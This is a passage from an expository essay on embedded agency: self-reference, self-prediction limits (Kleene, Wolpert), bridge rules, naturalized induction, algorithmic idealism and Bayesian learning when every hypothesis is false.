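The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. His proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program, as *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out, although nobody had yet built a computer to run it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states the theorem as follows. Let $f$ be any computable function that turns every program into some program. Then there is a program $e$ such that

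$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where $\varphi_e$ is whatever $e$ computes. However one rewrites programs, some program behaves exactly like its own rewritten version. If $f$ turns $x$ into a program that prints $x$, then $e$ prints itself. If $f$ turns $x$ into a procedure for building a machine from the blueprint $x$, then $e$ is the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed.

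The theorem applies to world models too. Let $f(x)$ be an agent that stores the exact laws and starting state of a world in which a computer runs program $x$. Then $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$, an agent with a perfect description of a world that contains $e$. Nobody has to know the finished text of such a program in advance, because one can write the instructions that use the text before it is complete. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's technique to construct sets of tiles that simulate themselves, with large blocks of tiles acting as single tiles.

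In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, a work on physics, Svozil (2016) concludes that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete theory of itself. He adds that no general procedure can find this theory from observations.

So an agent can be part of a world and still store an exact description of it. But its memory limits how irregular a world it can describe exactly. Laws and a starting state can be far shorter than the history that follows from them, but if the starting state includes a trillion independent coin flips, an agent with a billion bits of memory almost certainly can't store that state. An outside observer with the same amount of memory couldn't either, so the limit comes from the size of the memory rather than from being inside the world.

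### Working out the consequences in time

An agent with a perfect description may still not know what will happen. Svozil warns that a complete theory of oneself doesn't bring omniscience, because no single program can tell, for every program, whether that program will halt.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no computer can exactly simulate the universe it is in, so the agent could not run its description as an exact simulation. The simulation would have to include the computer, which would be running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on forever.

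In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself, if that universe meets two conditions. First, a computer must be able to calculate everything that anyone could measure in the universe, which is a version of the physical Church-Turing thesis. Second, the universe must be able to contain a computer that can run any program, with memory that grows as needed. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) adds that the simulated computers don't have to be weaker than the one running them.

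The endless recursion is not a problem as long as the simulation runs slower than the universe it simulates. Suppose the computer needs ten steps to simulate one step of its universe. After 1,000 steps, its simulation has reached step 100. The computer inside that simulation has simulated 10 steps, and the computer inside that one has simulated 1. At any moment, the original computer has only a few levels to track. Wolpert notes that people watching a simulation of their own universe would see it fall behind.

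An agent can't get ahead of its world by simulating all of it in full detail. If a computer in that world simulated two steps for each one it took, then after 1,000 steps its simulation would have reached step 2,000. That simulation would include the computer running its own simulation, which would have reached step 4,000. The simulation inside that one would have reached step 8,000, and so on without end. The computer would have to hold infinitely many levels at once.

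An agent inside the world can predict some events in advance by leaving out most of the world's detail. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because the orbits of the Earth and the Moon depend on very little else, and do not depend on what astronomers think. Where no such shortcut exists, an agent needs beliefs about consequences it has not yet computed.

### Predictions that the world can react to

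More computing power doesn't help if the prediction itself changes what happens. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and build the road so that the map is wrong.

Suppose the road can pass a hill on the east or on the west. If the map shows it on the east, the builders go west, and if the map shows it on the west, they go east. Let $m$ be the route on the map and $b(m)$ the route that the builders choose after reading it. An accurate map needs

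$$b(m) = m,$$

and neither route satisfies this. The mapmaker may know the builders' rule perfectly and have unlimited time to think about it, but every map they could publish is wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It defeats every possible answer by constructing a case that differs from each one.

The mapmaker can still know where the road will go. After publishing a map that shows the eastern route, they can confidently expect the western one, but only if they can hide that expectation from the builders. A dualistic agent is assumed to have a private place for its expectations, whereas an embedded agent keeps them in physical memory, which others may be able to read.

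Some forecasts can be accurate even when people react to them. Suppose that when forecasters announce that $f$ per cent of drivers will take a bridge, some drivers try to avoid the traffic, so that $80 - 0.6f$ per cent take it. A forecast of 50 per cent is then exactly right, even if every driver has read it. In the road builders' case, there is no forecast that would come true once announced, and Demski and Garrabrant's solution is to let predictions be random.

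The builders' method also works against the limited inductor. A world can run the inductor, check which bit it rates as more likely, and show it the other one. The inductor then loses at least one bit on every turn and never improves. A short program describes this world, but the program takes too long to run to be on the inductor's list. In many other worlds that contain it, the inductor can predict well. If its calculations don't affect what it observes, a program that leaves them out can predict its observations just as accurately.

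Svozil uses a diagonal argument to find limits on self-measurement. He assumes that a measurement always disturbs what it measures, so no outcome is left unchanged. One can then define a self-measurement that differs from everything the available procedures can produce. In classical physics, an observer could make the disturbance as small as they liked, such as by coupling a very light pendulum to a very heavy one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because any interaction exchanges at least one quantum.

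### Wolpert's inference devices

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position at one moment, and he thought it could know the whole future. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, shows what changes if this intellect is part of the universe it predicts. He gives a simpler version of the theory in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

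Let $U$ be the set of complete histories of the universe, past and future, that are possible under its laws. An inference device is a pair of functions on these histories. The setup $X(u)$ is how someone has configured the device in history $u$, including any question they have put to it. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The quantity of interest, such as the weather at noon, is another function, $\Gamma(u)$. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history $u$

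$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In other words, for each question of the form "Is it $\gamma$?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer. The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction. Wolpert's smallest example has three histories, and it can represent a weather forecast:

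| History | Setup | Answer | Weather at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, and in both the device correctly answers "Will it be clear?" Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" The device therefore infers the weather.

This test is easy to pass, because in history b the device gets credit for a correct "no" even if someone had asked it about something else. That makes the impossibility results stronger, since they apply even to devices that are right by accident.

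Wolpert proves that no device can infer everything, because none can infer its own conclusion. If a device is asked "Will your answer be no?", both yes and no are wrong. To answer correctly, it would need a setup that guarantees $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is impossible because its answer $Y(u)$ is either 1 (yes) or -1 (no).

The device can fail even on an ordinary question about the future that doesn't mention it. Suppose it answers at 11 o'clock, and take the set of states the universe could be in at noon if the answer is yes. If the question is whether the universe will be outside that set at noon, the device isn't guaranteed to answer correctly. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first gets wrong, and a third to choose between them, doesn't help, because the three together are a larger device.

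The proof assumes only that the device's setup and answers are part of the universe's history, and that the device must be right in every history with the chosen setup. It holds even in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and even if the device is more powerful than any Turing machine or can send signals faster than light. It also holds whether the answer comes before or after the event, and even if someone has programmed the correct value into the device beforehand.

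But Wolpert's theorem still allows a device to know a great deal. Every device has at least one thing it can't infer, though another device may be able to infer it. Wolpert rejects the stronger claim, made by some earlier writers, that a prediction about someone's future can never account for the effect of that person learning it. Control engineers routinely account for such effects, as the traffic forecasters did with the bridge.

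His result about pairs of devices rules out more. Suppose Bob and Alice each have a device, and any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable. If Bob's device could infer Alice's answers, it would have a setup that guarantees

$$Y_{\text{Bob}} = Y_{\text{Alice}}.$$

If Alice's device could also infer Bob's answers, it would have a setup for the question "Is Bob's answer no?", which guarantees

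$$Y_{\text{Alice}} = -Y_{\text{Bob}}.$$

Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Bob's answer would have to equal its own opposite, so the two devices cannot each infer the other, though one may still infer the other. Among devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

Distinguishability is an assumption about the universe that may not hold. If the universe's laws and starting conditions tie Bob's question to Alice's, the conflicting pair of questions may never occur, and each device may then be able to infer the other.

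Wolpert also defines a more demanding ability, strong inference, which more closely resembles one computer emulating another. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and still correctly answer either question about the resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Universal computers, by contrast, can all emulate one another.

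The limits are much weaker if a device only has to be right with high probability. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. He averages it over the questions, using the best setup for each. He constructs two distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. The clashing questions still occur together, but only in very unlikely histories.

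If the setups are statistically independent, he gets a limit that depends on how often each setup occurs. If each device has two setups that each occur half the time, the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4. For instance, both can reach an accuracy of 1/2 if each answers one question about the other device perfectly and does no better than chance on a second question. The limit loosens if each device is nearly always in the same setup, because the clashing questions then rarely come up together.

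### Agents in a bigger world

Wolpert's devices have no particular size or speed. A more practical version of the problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the results of their actions. According to the field's "big world hypothesis", the world is so much bigger than any agent that an agent should keep adapting rather than settle on a fixed solution. Researchers have usually modelled this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

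Some model worlds can run any algorithm, and every part of them follows the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell two steps ahead requires knowing the five-by-five block around it, and the block grows with each further step.

An agent in such a world is a finite pattern of cells. Some cells store its internal state, some receive input, and some hold its output. If the outside world can affect the internal cells only through the input cells, the agent and the rest of the world behave like a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. The boundary between agent and environment follows from how the cells are arranged, whereas AIXI assumes it.

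Because the agent has finitely many internal states, it can't produce some behaviours. With eight internal states and an unchanging input, for example, it can't repeat a pattern that takes nine steps. It also can't observe arbitrarily small parts of its world, since its input cells take up space. The world may need many steps to carry out one step of the agent. The agent therefore sees its surroundings in less detail than the world's rule specifies them, and reacts more slowly than the rule updates them.

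Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity. Let $K(s)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints a string $s$, and $K(s \mid p)$ the length of the shortest one that does so when given $p$. Over the next $T$ steps, the agent's interactivity is

$$I_T = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

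where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same simple thing scores close to zero, because its future is easy to describe anyway. An agent that behaves at random also scores close to zero, because its past says nothing about its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from what came before.

The highest interactivity an agent can reach provably grows with its capacity. It is at most the capacity plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of the capacity minus a constant. An agent can reach this lower bound by using part of its memory to record its past and the rest to search through possible futures with a smaller simulated agent.

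It is less clear whether interactivity measures adaptation. An agent that plays a random 1,000-bit recording on a loop would score about 1,000 bits over one cycle, because describing the next cycle takes about 1,000 bits without access to the agent's past and hardly any with it. Yet the agent learns nothing. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a thesis and acknowledge that it is speculative.

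No agent can compute its own interactivity exactly, so for their experiments they replace program length with prediction error. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future behaviour. They compare a copy frozen at the present moment with a copy that keeps learning along the way:

$$\hat{I}_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \left(\delta_{\text{frozen},\,t+k}^2 - \delta_{\text{learning},\,t+k}^2\right)$$

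Here $\delta$ is the prediction error at each step. The agent scores well if the frozen copy would predict its behaviour badly but the learning copy would predict it well. They prove that an agent pursuing this score does worse if it stops learning. For the predictor, this follows from the definition, since the two copies are identical if neither learns.

In the experiments, the agent sees only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network, the policy, turns that action into the next one, and a simple linear predictor forecasts what follows. At every step, the program plans ten actions and measures the prediction errors of two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning. It then adjusts the policy to widen the gap between those errors, so that the frozen copy predicts the actions badly while the learning copy can still predict them well.

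Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. Deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave that the predictor could follow as long as it kept learning. Networks with ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. Widening the linear networks raised their interactivity slightly, while adding depth raised it a lot but also made it fluctuate more.

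The networks had at most four layers, but training works backwards through all ten planned actions, so it behaves like training a network of 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. They also did not build agents inside the Game of Life or any other larger world, so the predictor in these experiments has to keep up only with the agent's own changing policy.

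## From models of isolated systems to a model of the whole universe

Astronomers can predict eclipses from inside the universe because they model only a small part of it. They draw a boundary around the Sun and its planets, and they measure where each body is and how fast it is moving on some starting date. They treat anything that acts on these bodies from outside as a given input, usually zero, since the other stars are too far away to matter. They also leave themselves and their telescopes out. For a planet of mass $m_i$ at position $x_i$, Newton's laws then give

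$$m_i \ddot{x}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{G\, m_i m_j\, (x_j - x_i)}{|x_j - x_i|^3} + F_i(t)$$

The left side is the planet's mass times its acceleration. The sum is the total pull of every other body inside the boundary, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. $F_i(t)$ is the force from outside the boundary. The equation doesn't determine this force, so the astronomer has to supply it, just as something outside AIXI's programs has to fill their action slot.

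When a prediction fails, an astronomer can expand the modelled system to include something that was left out. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was the outermost known planet, and it kept straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position, and astronomers could then include its pull, which they had previously left out, when calculating the path of Uranus.

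Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, calls this Newtonian idealisation. The astronomer calculates precisely how the system would behave if it contained only the known bodies, so any remaining error is a clue to something unknown. In what Weatherall calls Galilean idealisation, by contrast, people leave out a known complication, such as air resistance on a falling stone, to make the problem easier.

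A planet can also stray from its predicted path because the law used to predict it is wrong. When Mercury did so, Le Verrier predicted another planet close to the Sun, but there wasn't one. The error was in Newton's law of gravity, which Einstein replaced in 1915.

### Torretti's argument about cosmology

A model of the whole universe leaves nothing outside it, so its errors can't be explained by an outside body, as errors in the predicted orbit of Uranus were explained by Neptune. In 2000 the philosopher Roberto Torretti argued that this makes cosmology a doubtful sort of science, and Weatherall's paper is a reply to him.

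Einstein published the first model of the whole universe in 1917, and Torretti points out that no observation had prompted it. Einstein assumed that space is finite but has no edge, that matter fills it evenly, and that it never expands or contracts. His equations had no such solution, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to get one. About ten years later, astronomers found that distant galaxies are moving apart. In the models cosmologists use now, the universe can expand, but matter is still spread evenly through it. Torretti saw this change as a retreat to a weaker principle, and thought the data had only ruled models out.

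Torretti also doubted that anyone could improve these models as astronomers had improved theirs. In a small system, one can estimate what an approximation leaves out and put it back. A fully realistic model of the universe would have to include every detail, and he saw no sign that cosmologists were working towards one.

Weatherall answers that cosmologists do correct their models. They start with a perfectly even universe and add small irregularities. Such calculations helped to rule out theories in which dark matter consists of fast-moving particles. In the 1990s cosmologists also calculated how the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe should vary across the sky, depending on how much ordinary and dark matter there is. Once the WMAP satellite's first measurements of these variations came out in 2003, they could work out the amounts of both. In 1998 two groups who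 assumed that the universe is even at very large scales unexpectedly found that its expansion is speeding up.

Weatherall regards the principles as working rules that cosmologists would give up if the rules kept failing. One is that the physics found on Earth holds elsewhere. Another is that what observers see depends on their position and motion, so they have to correct for both. Cosmologists do this when they subtract the effect of the Earth's motion from their maps of the sky.

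This is a good defence of cosmology, but partly because it claims less for the field. According to Weatherall, cosmologists are modelling the universe at the largest scales they can observe, and they need not commit to what the model implies about the rest. They have reason to be cautious, since *On Under-determination in Cosmology* (2014) describes results by Manchak that, under general relativity, even ideal data about the observable universe do not settle which model is correct. A model at that scale also leaves out everything small, including the cosmologists, who appear only as a position and a velocity. That is enough for observing the sky, but a robot deciding whether to drop an anvil on its head needs a model that includes its own processor.

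### The circuit that became a radio

Engineers isolate their systems on paper too. A circuit diagram shows components and connections but not the room they are in. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the result of an automatic circuit search that was not limited to what such a diagram shows.

Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and let an evolutionary algorithm choose the settings. The algorithm tried each candidate circuit on the real board, measured its output, and bred the next generation from those that scored best. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily, running at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set the timing with capacitors, but Layzell didn't provide any. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so he also gave credit for strong output, even if it was only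 noise.

Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and the signal was stable enough during the two milliseconds the equipment sampled it. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

The radio waves were an outside influence that a circuit diagram leaves out, and the other steps of the idealisation also failed in the same laboratory. The boundary was wrong because the switches and tracks had become working parts of the circuit. The measuring equipment mattered too, since some circuits in earlier experiments had used Layzell's oscilloscope as a path to earth and stopped working when he unplugged it. The starting state also made a difference. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Setting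 them up again restarted them, but not if the switches were turned on in a different order, so they probably depended on leftover charge.

Representing the oscilloscope as a resistor made the simulated circuit work. The oscillators were harder to simulate. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the circuits should have contained did not oscillate, and Bird and Layzell could not say exactly how the real circuits worked.

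They argue that a search inside a simulation could never have found the radio, because simulated circuits respond only to the influences that a programmer has included. Similarly, an agent whose world model has a fixed list of inputs cannot account for influences missing from that list, such as radio waves, even though they can reach its circuits.

### Saying where the agent is

A model with input slots describes an open system, and the slots show where the agent connects to it. Extending the model to the whole universe, in an attempt to remove the blind spot, makes the system closed, so it has no input slots. The model then produces a complete history of atoms or fields, with no label showing which part is the agent. Squark (2015), in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, adds that laws of motion are not enough for such a model, because they don't specify how the universe began. The model also needs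 probabilities for the starting conditions and an account of how the agent fits in.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows how much can depend on locating the observer. Write out the whole numbers in binary and join them together:

$$1\;10\;11\;100\;101\;110\;111\;1000\;\ldots$$

A very short program can print a string that contains every finite string of bits. If a finite number of bits can record the history of the universe, the string contains that record and is, in a sense, a perfect theory of everything. But it is useless for prediction unless you know where in the string you are. If the record is a trillion bits long, specifying its position takes about a trillion bits, so you might as well write out the record itself.

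Hutter therefore judges a theory by the combined length of two descriptions:

$$\ell(\text{complete theory}) = \ell(\text{universe}) + \ell(\text{location of the observer})$$

Christiano's formula $u + i$, for an agent in an indestructible box, has the same two parts. The second part, which locates the agent in the universe, often takes few bits. When Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre, people had to specify which planet they were on, and three bits are enough to pick one out of eight. Picking one star out of a hundred billion takes about 37 bits. A model of a bigger universe is shorter overall if its simpler laws remove more bits than locating the agent adds.

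### Bridge rules

An agent needs more than a location, because its observations don't come in the same terms as its physics. A hypothesis about atoms predicts where atoms will be, while a camera delivers patches of colour. A bridge rule connects the two. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees four patches at a time, each of them cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the patches show its four neighbours. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

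| | Physical law | Bridge rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but there are several special cases in which tiles turn black or white | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta |
| Hypothesis B | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes | As in A, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |

The hypotheses predict different colours next. Until the next colours appear, Cai has to decide whether a complicated law with a simple bridge is more plausible than a simple law with a complicated bridge. If the special cases in A's law take 30 bits to write down and the exception in B's bridge takes 10, a prior based on total length favours B by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one.

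Cai has to weigh the complexity of both its world model and its bridge rules. If complex bridge rules carried no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some elaborate experience. If Cai insisted on the simplest possible bridge rules, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

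Solomonoff induction already accounts for part of this complexity. A program that simulates a universe must also select which bits to print as the agent's observations, and the code for this makes the program longer. But the program only needs a bridge to what the agent sees, while Bensinger also wants bridges to the hardware the agent uses to see, remember and decide.

*Bridge Collapse* (2014) criticises the common picture of an agent and its environment as two machines, each of which receives a copy of whatever the other prints. In that picture, the only bridge rule linking the environment to the agent's perceptions is that a 0 is perceived as a 0 and a 1 as a 1. No hypothesis of that form can describe a pill that erases memories. If the example agent, Cai, instead has a bridge rule linking its vision to a sensor on its left side, it can work out that losing the sensor would leave it acting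 on worse information. It then has a reason to protect the sensor, even if its programmers never mentioned it.

A model still needs to separate physics from observation to some degree. In 1976 a story-writing program called TALE-SPIN produced a story in which an ant fell into a river and gravity drowned. The program had treated gravity as a character that pulled the ant in and then drowned because it had no friends to rescue it. Bensinger wants to connect sensations and physical things closely while still distinguishing them.

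Bensinger objects to having the programmers fix the bridge rule permanently, because they don't know for certain which rule is correct, and the correct rule may change if the agent's hardware does. A commenter, V_V, doubted that the agent needs special help. People start out thinking of mind and body as separate but learn that drugs and injuries affect how they think, and V_V argued that a clever enough agent could learn this too. It could do so only if some of its hypotheses can express the idea, and Bensinger says that none can in the two-machine picture.

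*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* acknowledges that bridge rules also create a difficulty. Someone has to draw a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses, and may then penalise complexity too heavily on one side. In Cai's case, a bit of complexity in the bridge hypothesis might deserve a larger penalty than a bit in the physical hypothesis, and nobody knows the right ratio. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory, replaces the separate bridge rule with a "bridge transform", which determines which computations a physical universe is running.

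### Three questions without answers

Naturalized induction is Soares's name for the overall problem of how an agent can learn about a universe that contains and computes it. To pose his own problem, Solomonoff had to choose a set of possible environments, a way of scoring predictions, and weights for averaging the scores. Soares finds that all three choices are open again for an agent inside its universe.

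Solomonoff could count every program as a possible environment. But hardly any of those programs contain a given agent, and it would be strange to judge an agent by universes in which it doesn't exist. The obvious remedy is to keep only the universes that contain the agent's algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "contain". With a loose enough bridge rule, one could find the algorithm in an ordinary object such as a piece of fruit. Hutter's string of binary numbers includes the text of every program and a full record of every finite run, yet it is hard to say that anything in it is computing.

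Even a good definition might leave out the real universe. The best current theory of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physicists once thought the world was Newtonian. Soares wants the agent to be able to discover that its programmers' physics is wrong.

Scoring the agent is no easier. Log loss works well when the agent can only watch, but an agent that can act could cover its own camera and predict a black picture perfectly from then on. It is unclear whether that should count as success. Soares also asks whether an agent deserves a better score for building itself new sensors. If the score depends on the agent's goals, someone has to find the things the agent values inside the physics of each universe.

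The last choice is how to weight the universes. Soares expects simpler universes to get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, but measuring simplicity requires a language for describing universes, and he doubts that choosing this language will be trivial.

### Choosing the agent from outside

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go straight to scoring. The universe in their theory computes the agent, and can alter or destroy it, so the formula contains no separate actions or observations. Let $\pi_1$ be the program that the programmers start the agent with, and let $\pi_t$ be whatever occupies the agent's part of the universe at time $t$. The best agent is

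$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

$\Pi^{l}$ is the set of programs of up to $l$ bits, where $l$ is the maximum length the programmers are prepared to write. $\rho$ gives the probability of what the agent will turn into next, $u$ is how much the programmers value the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight they give to time $t$.

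One of their examples takes place on the grid of the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 for each step that the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy it. The best agent is the starting square whose heart has the longest expected survival, and if $l$ is large enough, that may require cells that detect and avoid gliders.

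The theory can also represent the Heating Up game, which the Legg-Hutter measure could not. Since $\rho$ covers the heat the agent's computing gives off, a program that already contains the way into the prize box outscores one that overheats while searching for it. But if $\rho$ specifies the box exactly, the formula finds the winning program by using unlimited computing power to compare every possible program, which no agent in the universe could do.

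Orseau and Ring deal with self-reference in the same way. An embedded agent that works out the effects of its actions must also work out the effects of its own calculations. Orseau and Ring don't say how it should do this. They evaluate every program from outside and choose the best, one that handles self-reference as well as it needs to, though they acknowledge that real programmers are part of the universe too.

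Soares's main objection is to $\rho$, which the programmers have to supply and which already contains their beliefs about the universe. Naturalized induction asks how a reasoner inside the universe could arrive at such beliefs, so a theory that takes them as given does little to answer that question. Orseau and Ring concede that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. They also can't avoid relying on $\rho$ by asking for an agent that does well in every universe, because, as they note, an environment that contains the agent's code can reward every agent except that one.

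### Starting from the agent's experience

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it as a simulation. The patient asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor laughs. In the doctor's view, there is a human being here now and there will be a program running later, and once the patient knows that, there is nothing left to ask.

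Müller thinks the question should have an answer, but that physics often fails to give one because it describes the world rather than what a particular observer will experience next. Cosmology has the same problem. Some models of the universe predict that random fluctuations will produce vastly more brains with false memories, known as Boltzmann brains, than brains that evolved on planets. These models predict how many of each there will be, but not the probability that your next experience will be a Boltzmann brain's.

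Müller's proposal has two postulates. First, all that matters about an agent at a given moment is its "self state", a pattern of information with no location in any world. Second, another self state always follows, with the probability that a universal method of induction would give it. In his simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a string of bits $x$, and each step adds one bit $b$:

$$\Pr(x \to xb) = \mathbf{M}(b \mid x)$$

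$\mathbf{M}$ is Solomonoff's prediction rule, which he meant as a guide to what an agent should believe. Müller instead makes it the law that governs what happens to the agent.

He then has to explain why people seem to live in a shared world with stable laws. For the bit model, he proves that for any computable process $\mu$, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the agent's experiences will eventually follow $\mu$ ever more closely, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. The guaranteed probability is larger for simpler processes, so an agent shouldn't be surprised to find itself in what looks like a world with simple laws. The program must specify the agent's place in that world as well as the world itself, as Müller notes in a footnote, so $K(\mu)$ still includes the length of a bridge rule.

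This gives Müller an answer about Boltzmann brains. On his view, you are the pattern that all the copies share, not one particular copy. Since your memories are full of regularities, you should expect those regularities to continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. Some readers will suspect solipsism, but Müller replies that under ordinary conditions the theory makes your friend Bob's experiences match what you see happen to him. Müller has to derive this match, which a physicist can take for granted.

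Critics usually object that nobody could check the theory's most striking predictions, such as the prediction that shutting down a simulation does not, in general, end the existence of the beings inside it. In his updated *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller answers that the theory also makes public predictions, and that success with those is evidence for the private ones. But the public predictions largely agree with ordinary physics, so they can't show that the theory's additional claims are true. Müller's best evidence is that the theory explains why the world has simple laws, which physicists usually just assume. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which builds on his work, at first presented several of its solutions as established, but its revised version treats the approach as a research programme.

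Bensinger's robot drops an anvil on its own head because its world model assumes that it will keep receiving observations. Müller's second postulate makes that assumption a law of nature, which is a more practical worry for an embedded agent. In the bit model, an agent can't even lose its memory, since each state contains all the earlier ones. Müller considers this a flaw and is working on a version that allows forgetting.

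He doesn't offer the theory as a method for agents to use. $\mathbf{M}$ is not computable, and no agent knows its own self state completely. His argument that the theory agrees with physics in ordinary cases also depends on realizability, since it assumes that a computable process generates the agent's experiences.

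## Learning when every hypothesis is false

An agent can apply Bayes' rule even when all its hypotheses are false, and their weights will still add up to one. A false hypothesis can therefore end up with nearly all the weight just because its rivals fit the data even worse. If two false hypotheses fit equally well, the weight can move back and forth between them forever.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

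Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities: that it lands heads one time in three, or two times in three. The agent starts with equal weights. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and tails is half as likely, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails

$$\frac{P(\text{bias } 2/3 \mid \text{flips})}{P(\text{bias } 1/3 \mid \text{flips})} = 2^{\,h-t}$$

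The exponent goes up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin, so it follows a random walk. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the agent is 99.9% sure that the bias is 2/3. But a random walk of this kind always returns to zero eventually and reaches every level on the other side, so tails will later be ten ahead, and the agent will then be 99.9% sure that the bias is 1/3.

The swings never stop, and they get larger. After 10,000 flips, there is about a 93% chance that the agent is at least 99.9% sure of one hypothesis or the other. A lead of 100 is common by then and gives odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1.

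Both hypotheses predict equally badly in the long run. Someone who knows that the coin is fair loses one bit per flip. The hypothesis of 2/3 loses 0.585 bits on heads and 1.585 bits on tails, so its average extra loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 - 1 \approx 0.085 \text{ bits per flip.}$$

By symmetry, the hypothesis of 1/3 loses the same amount. Under the loss guarantee, the agent's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit, but after 10,000 flips it is still about 810 bits greater than the loss of someone who knows the true probability. If the agent had never updated its original equal weights, it would have given heads the correct probability of one half on every flip.

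### What the loss guarantee leaves out

MIRI lists several problems that can arise without realizability even though the loss guarantee holds. The weights may never settle, as with the coin. The agent may also be poorly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it considers 67% likely happen about 67% of the time, but the coin agent gives heads a probability of almost exactly 2/3 for thousands of flips at a stretch, while heads comes up half the time.

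Giving the agent more hypotheses may or may not help. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that starts by treating every possible coin bias as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule. If the coin strictly alternates, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best any fixed bias can do. If the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and the other side then comes up for a run twice as long.

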